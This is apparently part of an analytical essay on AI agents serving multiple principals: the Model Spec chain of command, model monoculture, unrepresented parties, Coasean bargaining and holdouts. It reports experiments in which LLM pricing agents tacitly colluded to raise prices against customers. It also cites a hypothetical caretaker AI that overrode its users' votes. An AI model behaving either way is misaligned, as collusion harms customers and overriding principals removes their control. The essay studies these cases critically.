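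In one worse equilibrium, each principal bids 9 for her favourite and nothing for the other options. Options a and c tie, so the agent may choose a, although it is worth only 10 in total. Neither principal can gain by changing her bids alone, because to get b she would have to offer at least 9 for it, and it is worth only 6 to her. If the agent chooses a, principal 1 gains 1, principal 2 gains nothing and the agent gets 9.

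This deadlock is fragile, because principal 2 loses nothing by also offering 6 for b. If she does, principal 1 can get b by adding 3, gaining 3 instead of 1. More generally, Bernheim and Whinston show that every principal has a best response that is a truthful menu. If the principals can talk to one another, even if they can't make binding promises, only the outcomes of truthful equilibria are stable.

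But choosing the option with the highest total value does not give the principals equal influence. If the agent valued a dollar from principal 1 twice as much as a dollar from principal 2, the totals for a, b and c would be 20, 18 and 9, and it would choose a. The agent also profits from conflict between the principals. If c were worth 11 to principal 2 instead of 9, the agent would still choose b, but the payment it receives would rise to 9 and principal 1's gain would fall to 1.

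### When one agent can do something different for everyone

So far the agent has made one choice for everybody. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) examines principals who each contract over a separate outcome and care only about their own. Given the menus of options that the other principals offer the agent, each principal faces an ordinary problem with a single agent. But menus that are individually best may be incompatible. Suppose Rosa and Sam each let a handyman choose between a morning and an afternoon visit, and both would prefer the morning. He can't do both jobs at once and doesn't care who goes first, so no way of breaking the tie suits both of them.

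The difficulty disappears if the handyman's preferences are separable, meaning that how he ranks Rosa's options does not depend on what he does for Sam. He can then break ties among each client's options in that client's favour, and Feng shows that the individually best menus form an equilibrium. These menus are not necessarily the best ones for the principals as a group.

Because a model can run many copies at once, it can help one farmer write to her bank and still help her neighbour. Most everyday uses of a shared model therefore involve little of the competition that common agency normally creates.

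Sharing an agent in this way can even strengthen the principals. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) models an agent that can act differently for each principal, and principals that pool the results they observe. With enough identical principals, they can capture almost the whole value of the agent's work while paying little for it, because the pooled results show fairly accurately what the agent is doing. Users of a shared model might benefit similarly. A thousand farmers who compared the fertiliser advice they got from their AI could probably tell whether it favours a particular brand, which one farmer cannot do alone.

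The copies still share the same training, which is the only action that applies to every user. The company takes this action before any user types anything.

### Whose instructions prevail

Users may pay the company a subscription, but they do not pay the model for each decision, so they cannot outbid one another as in a menu auction. AI companies instead rank the people who may give instructions. OpenAI sets out its ranking in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the ranking on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers, the companies and programmers who build products on the models, direct those products within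 the boundaries. Users direct the model's work within OpenAI's boundaries and the developer's directions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. Root-level instructions come only from the Spec, and neither developers nor users can override them. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context can implicitly override guidelines. Under this chain of command, if a seed shop tells its assistant to discuss only the shop's seeds and a farmer asks for the cheapest seeds anywhere, the assistant should follow the shop's restriction as long as it is within OpenAI's rules.

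In the menu auction, a principal who cared enough could always change the result. Here, a user can't overrule the shop, and the shop can't overrule OpenAI, however strongly they feel. If a root-level rule excluded option b, the model would have to choose between a and c, even though b was worth the most to the two principals together.

Control therefore lies partly with users and partly with OpenAI. Within the boundaries, different requests produce different results, so users have individual control. But a root-level rule would stay even if every user told the model to drop it. Users can switch to another company's model or campaign for a new law, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) invited public discussion of how to improve it, but OpenAI decides what it contains. In October, for example, OpenAI moved the principle that models should control and communicate their side effects from root level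 to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. A user can now waive a principle that may protect her neighbours, although neither she nor they had a vote on the change.

OpenAI also influences choices that it leaves to users. If nine in ten users never change a default set by OpenAI, that default determines what happens for them, even though any of them could have changed it.

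There is a good argument for a fixed ranking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. Users may well have more control under clear limits than with a model that weighs the merits of every request. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec also rule out a model like the farmers' caretaker, which refused to flood the marsh because it predicted that they would regret it. A model may point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as her decision. OpenAI still controls the limits themselves, though somebody has to set them.

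OpenAI does not fully control its models either. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more. Anthropic's approach may work better in cases nobody foresaw, but users will probably find it harder to predict whose wishes will prevail.

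### Acting for the buyer and the seller

A ranking of OpenAI, developers and users does not settle a conflict between two users of equal rank. Suppose a farmer will sell her van for $8,000 or more, and a buyer will pay up to $10,000. Both ask the same AI to get them the best price. It can serve both by arranging a sale, but it cannot get the best price for both. Unless they give it a rule for dividing the $2,000 difference, its training will determine how much each gets.

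The law has long dealt with human agents who serve more than one principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the common law of agency to AI and identifies loyalty as one of the main problems. Under that law, an agent ordinarily may act for both sides of a deal only if both know about it and consent, and must then treat both fairly. An AI is not a legal person, so these duties would have to fall on the people or companies that deploy it.

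Kolt warns that the usual safeguards of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at unprecedented speed and scale. For instance, if a model's tendencies lowered the price of a van by $100, the buyer and seller probably wouldn't notice. Over a million such sales, sellers would lose $100 million to buyers.

Consent may also mean little if most people use the same few models. Bernheim and Whinston note that many manufacturers' agents refuse to represent directly competing products, but the company behind a popular model can hardly turn away everyone who might deal with an existing customer.

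It can, however, give each side a separate copy that cannot see the other side's instructions. The buyer's copy then does not know that the farmer would accept $8,000. This largely turns common agency back into one agent per principal, and the price depends on how the two copies bargain. The copies still have the same training, so any habit that favours buyers could affect both.

It also matters that the AI takes no payments. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, if two parties bid to influence how an agent divides a fixed sum between them, they raise their offers until the agent gets all of it. So a broker who sold favours to both sides of the van deal could end up with the whole $2,000. An AI has no use for the money, but a company that sold influence over its model's recommendations would be in the broker's position.

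Rivals who share an agent can gain at other people's expense. Bernheim and Whinston suggest that a common agent may help competitors collude, even if they never make an agreement. In the earlier example of two firms with separate profit-maximising AIs, the price was 1/3 and each firm earned 1/9. If one AI maximised their joint profit, it would raise the price to 1/2 and each firm would earn 1/8. The firms would have more control over the market, and their customers would pay 50% more per unit.

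### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one AI model may all choose the same thing, even if each serves only one principal and never communicates with the others. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency by asking 301 people and 16 language models for simple answers, such as a colour, a flower or a city. They asked some people just to answer, rewarded others for matching a randomly chosen partner, and rewarded the rest for answering differently from their partner. They gave the models equivalent instructions and compared each model's answers with those of its copies. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

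| | Just answer | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The models understood the task, since their answers agreed more when they were trying to match and less when they were trying to differ. In the second case, they often correctly concluded in their written reasoning that they should pick something obscure, but copies that reason alike can pick the same obscure thing. Agreement ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Ballestero and colleagues collected the data in November 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

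Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When different models were paired and asked just to answer, they agreed 36% of the time, still far more often than people did. Telling a model to list many answers and pick one at random also helped, as did a setting that makes a model's output more random, although that setting made matching harder.

Agreement is useful when people need to coordinate, such as when farmers who cannot talk to one another must all pick the same day to flush a canal. It is harmful when people benefit from variety. Ballestero and colleagues illustrate this with two firms that each use an AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. The AIs can study either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If one studies CVs and the other letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive. If both study the same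 documents, the figure is 69%, because both firms then make the same mistakes.

For applicants, the difference can be much larger. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all rely on identical judgements, the chance is one in five. Each employer controls its own hiring, but none decided that the same people should be rejected everywhere. This can happen even if no employer reacts to any other, so looser coupling would not prevent it.

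Copies do not behave uniformly in every setting. Ballestero and colleagues cite a study by Imas and others that found no evidence that bargaining through AI was more uniform than bargaining between people. They point out that buyers and sellers have different roles and conflicting interests, unlike the participants in their own experiment.

### How much agreement is too much

Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether models agree more than they should. A common method compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. If two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, we would expect both to be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%.

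Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest right. Each model still gets 80% right overall. They agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% of all questions, even though neither influences the other and they share no special weakness.

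When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in data on 72 language models and about 14,000 questions, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample misses a question because of the same flaw in its training, the method will classify the question as hard and hide the flaw. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, but it reappeared when they added other companies' models to the comparison. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

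This objection is weaker against Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, because naming a flower is easy and has no right answer. Their comparison between models and people depends on which people they asked, though, and they deliberately recruited only fluent English speakers in the United States. A more varied group would probably have agreed with each other less often, which would make the models look more uniform by comparison.

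The choice of baseline affects what would help an applicant whom ten employers have rejected, although it doesn't change her situation. If the employers' AIs share a flaw, some of the employers could switch to a different model. If her CV is hard to assess, a different model will probably reject her too, and she would do better with an employer who offers her an interview.

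## People affected by AI who have no AI acting for them

The applicant whom ten employers rejected dealt with ten AIs, none of which worked for her. She is an unrepresented party, meaning someone who is affected by an outcome but has no AI acting for them. The result of the outcome function, g(a₁, …, aₙ), affects her, but none of the actions a₁ to aₙ is hers. She can still write letters or go to court, but that may not help if the AIs settle the matter before she hears about it.

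### A deal that an outsider pays for

Suppose two delivery firms can save money by opening a shared night depot. Each firm would gain $5,000 a year, and the noise would cost the owner of the guesthouse next door $20,000 a year. Both firms have obedient AIs that can bargain freely and make binding agreements. The deal benefits both firms, so the AIs sign it, and the three parties together end up $10,000 a year worse off.

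The two firms control this outcome together, because the depot would not open if they jointly decided against it. The guesthouse owner has no control, since the AIs would sign the same deal even if it cost her 200. The principals can therefore collectively control an outcome while some of the people it affects have no control over it.

In the aquifer case, everyone who suffers from heavy pumping also pumps, so all ten farmers would gain from an agreement to pump less. The two firms already have their agreement and have no reason to reopen it. Better bargaining between AIs could save the aquifer, but the guesthouse owner would be safer if the firms' AIs bargained badly. Her best hope is that the firms care about her. If each firm gave her losses more than a quarter of the weight it gives its own, neither would want the depot.

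If the owner had an AI too, it could offer each firm 6 to drop the plan. Both would accept, and she would lose 12 instead of 20. If she also had a legal right to quiet nights, the firms would need her consent. They could offer her at most the 10 they stood to gain together, so she would refuse and lose nothing. The AI lets her bargain, but her legal rights determine whether the plan goes ahead if there is no deal.

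People can lack proper representation in four ways:

- They have no access to a capable AI.
- They cannot instruct one, like young children and people not yet born.
- They have an AI that is much weaker than the ones it deals with.
- They are subject to an AI that works for a firm or a state, like a customer whose price a shop's AI sets.

These overlap. For instance, a couple's AIs may negotiate custody of a toddler who cannot instruct any AI and whose parents want different things.

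### How many people have access

About 2 billion people are offline, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 33.0% in the United States, 28.8% across the Global North and 16.2% across the Global South. In the previous quarter, it was 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. Use grew by about 5% in both regions, but the gap between them widened by half a percentage point.

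The World Bank's *Making AI work* reports more than 3 billion monthly users of generative AI. Microsoft's percentage implies only about a billion working-age users, so the two organisations probably define use differently. By either count, most of the world's 8.3 billion people do not use AI.

Internet access alone will not close the gap in AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with few digital resources, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

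These figures also overstate how many people have an AI acting for them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes access to a model from access to a working agent, which also requires software, connections to other services and some skill in directing it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may not have an agent that can contest her electricity bill.

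### Weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each person had $100 to spend and explained in a short interview what to buy and sell. After that, nobody could intervene. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, acted for everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

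In a market where the median price was $12, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model acted for them. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices.

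This was a small pilot among colleagues, but other experiments also found that weaker agents did worse. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), sellers with a weaker agent than the buyer's earned 9.5% less, and buyers with a weaker agent than the seller's paid about 2% more. In one test in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the least capable group of models accepted loss-making contracts 22% of the time, mid-range models 0.6% and the best models never. The worst of these failures may therefore disappear as cheap models improve. Smaller disadvantages may last longer, partly because the people affected don't notice them.

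Sharp and colleagues add that the number of agents a person has matters as well as the agents' quality. A landlord who can run a thousand copies of a model can compare every flat in the city and contest every complaint, while a tenant with one copy of the same model cannot.

### Pricing agents that cooperate at customers' expense

Sellers' AIs affect customers even if the customers have AIs of their own. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 periods and its own firm's sales and profits, wrote notes for the next period, and chose a price. Each agent was instructed to maximise its user's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or that the rival was an AI, and the agents could communicate only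 through their prices.

Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium if the firms meet only once, was 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One added that the agent should not undermine profitability, which led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, which led to a lower average price of 1.69, still well above the competitive price.

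The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a higher price. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions, and the average price was 1.79.

The experiment's demand formula shows what such a price costs customers. If both firms charge 1.79 instead of 1.47, each gains about 10 per period, while customers lose about 28. This is the depot deal again, with customers in place of the guesthouse owner. (The GPT-5.2 agents actually gained their firms only about 5 each, because they did not all hold that price.)

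Other researchers got similar results only under some conditions. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first set of instructions, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second set, the average price was below the competitive level.

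*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1 and varied the sellers. An agent counted as patient if it was instructed to value long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
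| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found high prices in markets with four sellers, although the previous result suggests that customers are fairly safe when there are many. Lee used the cheapest models from four AI companies. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. The figure was 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT captured none of it, even though customers paid more, because their prices rose above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. Mixing models did not by itself weaken collusion.

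How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two firms selling identical products, where the cheaper firm gets every sale. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price each period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of past results and revised their strategy every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price.

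Obedient pricing agents will therefore not always overcharge, and real customers may have options that the simulations leave out, such as buying as a group. But sellers, not customers, choose the models, the instructions and the data. Lee cites evidence from outside the laboratory that margins at German petrol stations rose where both of two local rivals adopted an older kind of pricing software, but not where only one did.

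Each of these agents served only its own firm, and together they achieved some of the cooperation that the ten farmers need. Lee notes that an antitrust violation generally requires an agreement between firms, which may not exist if each firm only told its AI to make money. Garra found that a warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Making firms expect to pay damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding an extra seller that priced at random worked even better.

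### Whether everyone affected should have a say

The guesthouse owner could appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He starts from the problem that a group cannot choose its members by vote, because somebody must first decide who may vote.

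The principle faces a similar problem. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who takes part. If only the two firms decide, the depot opens and the guesthouse suffers. If the guesthouse owner has a veto, the depot stays shut and she loses nothing, so she might seem to have had no claim to a say. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since a group could in principle decide almost anything, almost everyone in the world would get a say in almost every decision.

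Many critics take this as a reason to reject the principle. Goodin accepts the conclusion. Because a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, he also considers limiting what groups may do to outsiders or making groups compensate them. If the firms had to compensate the guesthouse owner in full, they would drop the depot, because they would owe her 20 and gain only 10. If the depot cost her only 6, they could compensate her and still share a gain of 4.

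Robert Nozick raised a different objection in 1974. If four men propose to a woman, her answer greatly affects all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

Narrower versions of the principle include fewer people or give them unequal influence:

- **Only people whom the decision binds have a say.** This is often called the all-subjected principle. It gives residents a vote on the laws they must obey, but gives nothing to the guesthouse owner or to overcharged customers, because nobody is ordering them to do anything.
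- **Only people with important interests at stake have a say.** This would include customers who need insulin but not those who want ping-pong balls. It does not answer Nozick, since marriage is important to the suitors too.
- **People have a say in proportion to their stakes.** Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed this in 2010. The guesthouse owner has 20 of the 30 at stake, so she would get two thirds of the votes and could block the depot. But somebody has to measure the stakes, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own.

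AI weakens the practical objection to including everyone. No one has time to vote on thousands of decisions a day, but an AI that knew its principal's views could vote on every decision. AI does not affect Nozick's objection, because a woman's right to choose whom to marry does not depend on how hard it would be to organise a vote.

### A loyal AI for everyone

One proposal is to give every person an AI that is loyal to them alone. It would help most with problems that people could solve if they had more time or expertise. Sharp and colleagues suggest that publicly provided agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out on them, and that shopping agents could compare offers and flag deceptive prices. The guesthouse owner's AI could spot the depot plan early and find neighbours who also object.

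An AI representative would help people use the power they already have, but it would not necessarily give them more. If no employer needs a man's labour and he has no savings, even an excellent representative would have little to bargain with. He may still have a vote and legal rights, which his AI could help him use.

At $20 a month each, AIs for 8.3 billion people would cost about $2 trillion a year. Cheaper models could greatly reduce this cost, but people would also need an internet connection. The ITU reports that in the least developed countries a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of average income.

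Whoever pays for people's AI representatives may also want to influence them. A company that offers free representatives and sells advertising has a reason to steer their recommendations. A government is often the other party in disputes about tax, benefits or policing. It could reasonably require every representative to obey the law, and then change the law to make them serve its own ends. Some governments pay public defenders to argue against the state in court, so public funding and loyalty to the client can coexist. But this depends on independent courts and professional rules, and budget cuts can still weaken it.

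Giving everyone access to an AI agent would not make those agents equally capable. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two remedies that others have suggested, a guaranteed baseline service and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar capability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. Matching agents by capability could protect a tenant from her landlord's stronger AI, but only if the landlord could not choose another tenant who did not insist on matching.

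A representative also needs accurate information about what its principal wants. In Anthropic's market, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Some people will refuse to use an AI for ethical or practical reasons, and Sharp and colleagues warn that these people could be at a disadvantage if public services come to assume that everyone has an agent.

Young children and future generations would still be left out. An AI can look after a toddler's interests, but an adult has to decide what those are. People not yet born have no intentions for an AI to follow. The ten farmers could appoint an AI to argue for whoever will farm their land in 2100, and it might persuade them to leave more water in the ground. But if the ten can dismiss this AI, it protects future farmers only as far as the ten allow. An AI they cannot dismiss resembles the caretaker that ignored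 their votes, except that the people it serves cannot yet tell it when it is wrong.

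## Whether AI agents can bargain their way to collective control

If everyone affected by an outcome has an obedient AI, and the AIs are equally capable, then the inference from obedient AIs to human control has a good defence. Each of the ten farmers can ask her AI what will happen if things go on as they are. It will tell her that all ten AIs are about to pump heavily and that she will end up $5,000 worse off than if they all held back. She will ask what she can do about it, and her AI will contact the other nine and come back with a draft agreement. If the farmers still drained their aquifer, a defender of the inference would conclude that their AIs had not really served them.

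### Good advice and what people do with it

Advice from AIs might protect people even if they never reach an agreement. Shareholders and directors want to keep their power, so they can ask their AIs whether a new way of running the company would take it away, and vote against the change if so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader claim, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that an obedient AI can copy any strategy a disobedient AI uses to gain influence and still let its principal decide how to use the gains. If so, people who start with most of the world's resources should keep most of the influence.

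This argument is about people's shares of influence, and a farmer can keep her share while everyone ends up worse off. Heavy pumping is the strategy worth copying in the aquifer case. If all ten AIs copy it, each farmer still has a tenth of the water, but the water table falls. The farmers need an agreement to save the aquifer.

A deal may be hard to reach even with excellent advice. Firms compete with one another, as do states and the factions within each, so competition at one level can undo a deal at another. Good advisers may be enough if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, people may lose collective control even though they see it coming.

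An AI that follows a person's preferences does not make her wiser. A farmer who hates quarrels may tell her AI never to raise the subject of water with the neighbours. If her well runs low ten years later and she regrets this, that does not mean the AI disobeyed her, because her wish for peace conflicted with her wish for water. The AI could have pressed her until she put the water first, but then the foresight would have come from its trainers, and she would have had less control over the AI.

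Foolish decisions do more damage when the outcome is shared. If half of a town's savers ignore good financial advice, the other half still benefit from following it. If five of the ten farmers hold back and five pump heavily, each of the five who hold back loses $5,000, the same as if all ten had pumped heavily.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI help improves bargaining in groups. They had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours that were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. Over nine turns, players proposed trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones. Each game offered them one of three kinds of help, all from the same Google model. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player without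 letting her change anything.

Groups without AI achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added, and how many players would choose it for another game.

| Help available | Added to the group's gain | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | 2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | 8.4 | 19% |

The adviser's proposals were better than the players' own, but players often changed or ignored them and went back to more cautious trades. Only the delegate seems to have helped much, and even that result is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help. Time pressure may also have reduced the adviser's benefit, since the model took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt the defence from good advice, because players with an adviser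 used the control it left them to turn down some of the gains. Players who preferred the adviser often praised how well it worked, and many also liked its ease of use or the control they kept.

### The Coase theorem and cheap bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often deal with externalities by negotiating, without a tax or a regulator. According to *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025), the Coase theorem is usually taken to mean that rational parties will reach an efficient result by themselves if property rights are well defined and there are no transaction costs (the costs of making a deal). If a result is not Pareto-efficient, someone has a reason to propose a better one, and the rest have no reason to refuse, especially if they get a share of the gain.

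Suppose each farmer has a right to pump as much as she likes. Heavy pumping earns one farmer $4,000 after her own share of the damage and costs her nine neighbours $1,000 each. If each neighbour pays her $500 to hold back, she gets $4,500 and each neighbour is $500 better off. Now suppose the neighbours have a right to an undisturbed water table. She would have to pay them $9,000 to pump heavily, which is more than the $4,000 she would earn. She holds back in both cases, but the rights determine whether she is paid to do so.

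Coase did not state the theorem exactly, and Lü shows that some precise versions of it are false. For example, trades between two people can stall. If Rosa wants Sam's pump, Sam wants Tariq's trailer and Tariq wants Rosa's plough, no two of them can make a swap that pleases both. Somebody has to notice that a three-way exchange would work.

AI agents should be good at bargaining. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that they will dramatically reduce transaction costs. Agents can search for partners, find out what their principals want, check identities and help to enforce contracts at lower cost than people can. If 1,000 farmers shared an aquifer, bargaining between every pair would take 499,500 negotiations, which is far too many for people but not for AIs. Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, such as congestion, and leave open whether people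 will be better off overall.

Cheaper negotiation removes the obstacles that consist of time, distance and legal fees. Others would remain even if it were free.

### Secrets that block good deals

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can prevent worthwhile trades however easy it is to talk. Suppose the owner of a van and a possible buyer each value it at somewhere between nothing and $10,000, with all values equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. They should trade whenever the buyer values the van more. But the owner has a reason to exaggerate her value and the buyer to understate his, so some good sales don't happen.

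One way to remove the incentive to lie is to charge the buyer only what the van is worth to the owner, and pay the owner what it is worth to the buyer. Neither can then improve the price by lying. But if the van is worth $4,000 to her and $7,000 to him, someone else has to provide the other $3,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can achieve every worthwhile sale if both parties must join it willingly and it gets no outside money. In this example, the best procedure leads to a sale only if the van is worth at least $2,500 more to the buyer than to the owner. It misses 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the total gain, because the sales it misses are those with the smallest gains.

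The same theorem applies to AIs that negotiate for the two parties. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of market designs, concludes that this kind of impossibility "relocates rather than disappears", so designers can choose only where the loss falls and whether anyone can see it. AIs could reduce the loss if they could prove what their principals had told them. But a buyer who knew this might not tell his AI how much he wanted the van.

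The loss can be small in practice. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models bargained 9,840 times over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew the demand for the product. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the gain that fully informed parties could have had. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. If delay greatly reduced the value of a deal, the extra rounds would lose 21% to 34% of the possible gain, but AIs can exchange offers in seconds, so the real loss would usually be much smaller.

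Only one side had a secret in those negotiations, which is an easier case than the one Myerson and Satterthwaite considered. In the chip game, where every player had secrets, simulated all-AI groups achieved about 60% of the possible gain. They did better than people but still missed many good trades.

### Free riders and holdouts

Suppose now that the farmers have no secrets, and that their AIs can write contracts that bind everyone who signs. Signing is voluntary, and farmers who don't sign will pump heavily. The table compares each farmer's income with what she would earn if all ten limited their pumping.

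| Farmers who sign | Each signatory | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $5,000 worse off |
| 5 | $5,000 worse off | no change |
| 6 | $4,000 worse off | $1,000 better off |
| 9 | $1,000 worse off | $4,000 better off |
| 10 | no change | – |

Six farmers gain by signing, because each loses $4,000 instead of $5,000. A seventh would not want to join, since she would go from gaining $1,000 to losing $3,000. If a contract lapses once it stops benefiting its signatories, none of the six will leave either, because the contract would then lapse and whoever left would lose $5,000 again. So six farmers hold back and the other four free-ride.

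The AIs could instead propose a contract that takes effect only if all ten farmers sign. A farmer who believes there will be no other deal should sign, because her choice is between losing nothing and losing $5,000. But if one farmer refuses, the other nine still gain by making a contract without her, and she ends up $4,000 better off than if she had signed. Every farmer can therefore hold out for payment. Her signature is worth $1,000 to each of the other nine, so she could ask them for a total of anywhere between $4,000 and $9,000.

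Good AIs on both sides will spot these tactics sooner, which speeds up the talks but does not change any figure in the table. Larger groups make the problem worse if each member's decision matters less to the others.

### Why the seven firms cannot agree

The owners in the AI layoff model have a similar problem. All seven would earn more if they automated 35% of their tasks instead of 65%, and they can negotiate for free.

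Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas work out what happens if *M* of the *N* firms decide jointly. In the notation used earlier, each member automates a share (*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, because members consider the sales their automation costs one another but not the sales it costs outsiders. With the same numbers as before, six firms acting together would automate 40% of their tasks, while the seventh would stay at 65%. The seventh would gain 0.091 per original worker, compared with 0.048 for each of the six and 0.061 for each firm in a full agreement, so every firm would prefer to be the one that stays out. By the same arithmetic, no agreement between more than three firms is stable, and an agreement between three would lower the average automation rate only from 65% to 61%.

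Even a three-firm deal works only if firms can bind one another, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give reasons to doubt. A promise alone to automate less will not hold, because automating 65% remains each firm's best choice. If one firm secretly broke a seven-firm agreement, its gain would rise from 0.061 to 0.106. The other firms cannot easily check for this, because each firm organises its work internally. They also cannot undo the damage by retaliating, because automation is expensive to reverse.

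Giving each worker an AI to bargain for her would help the workers, but it would not solve the owners' problem. Suppose these AIs win severance pay of 0.3 for each automated task, where the wage is 1. Automation then saves each firm less, and displaced workers have more to spend. The share of tasks that the seven firms automate falls to 37%, but the share that would be best for the owners jointly also falls, to 20%. Much of the remaining harm is lost sales at rival firms. The people still working at those firms keep their wages, so their AIs have nothing to negotiate about.

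Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is the firms' incentives, not the cost of negotiating. They are right as long as nobody can enforce an agreement. If AIs could verify each firm's automation rate from its payroll records, and a court imposed large enough penalties for rates above 35%, exceeding that limit would no longer be each firm's best choice. But the court might decide that the agreement was an illegal cartel.

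### Contracts and programs that change the game

A binding contract works by changing the payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. Each player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both do better by cooperating.

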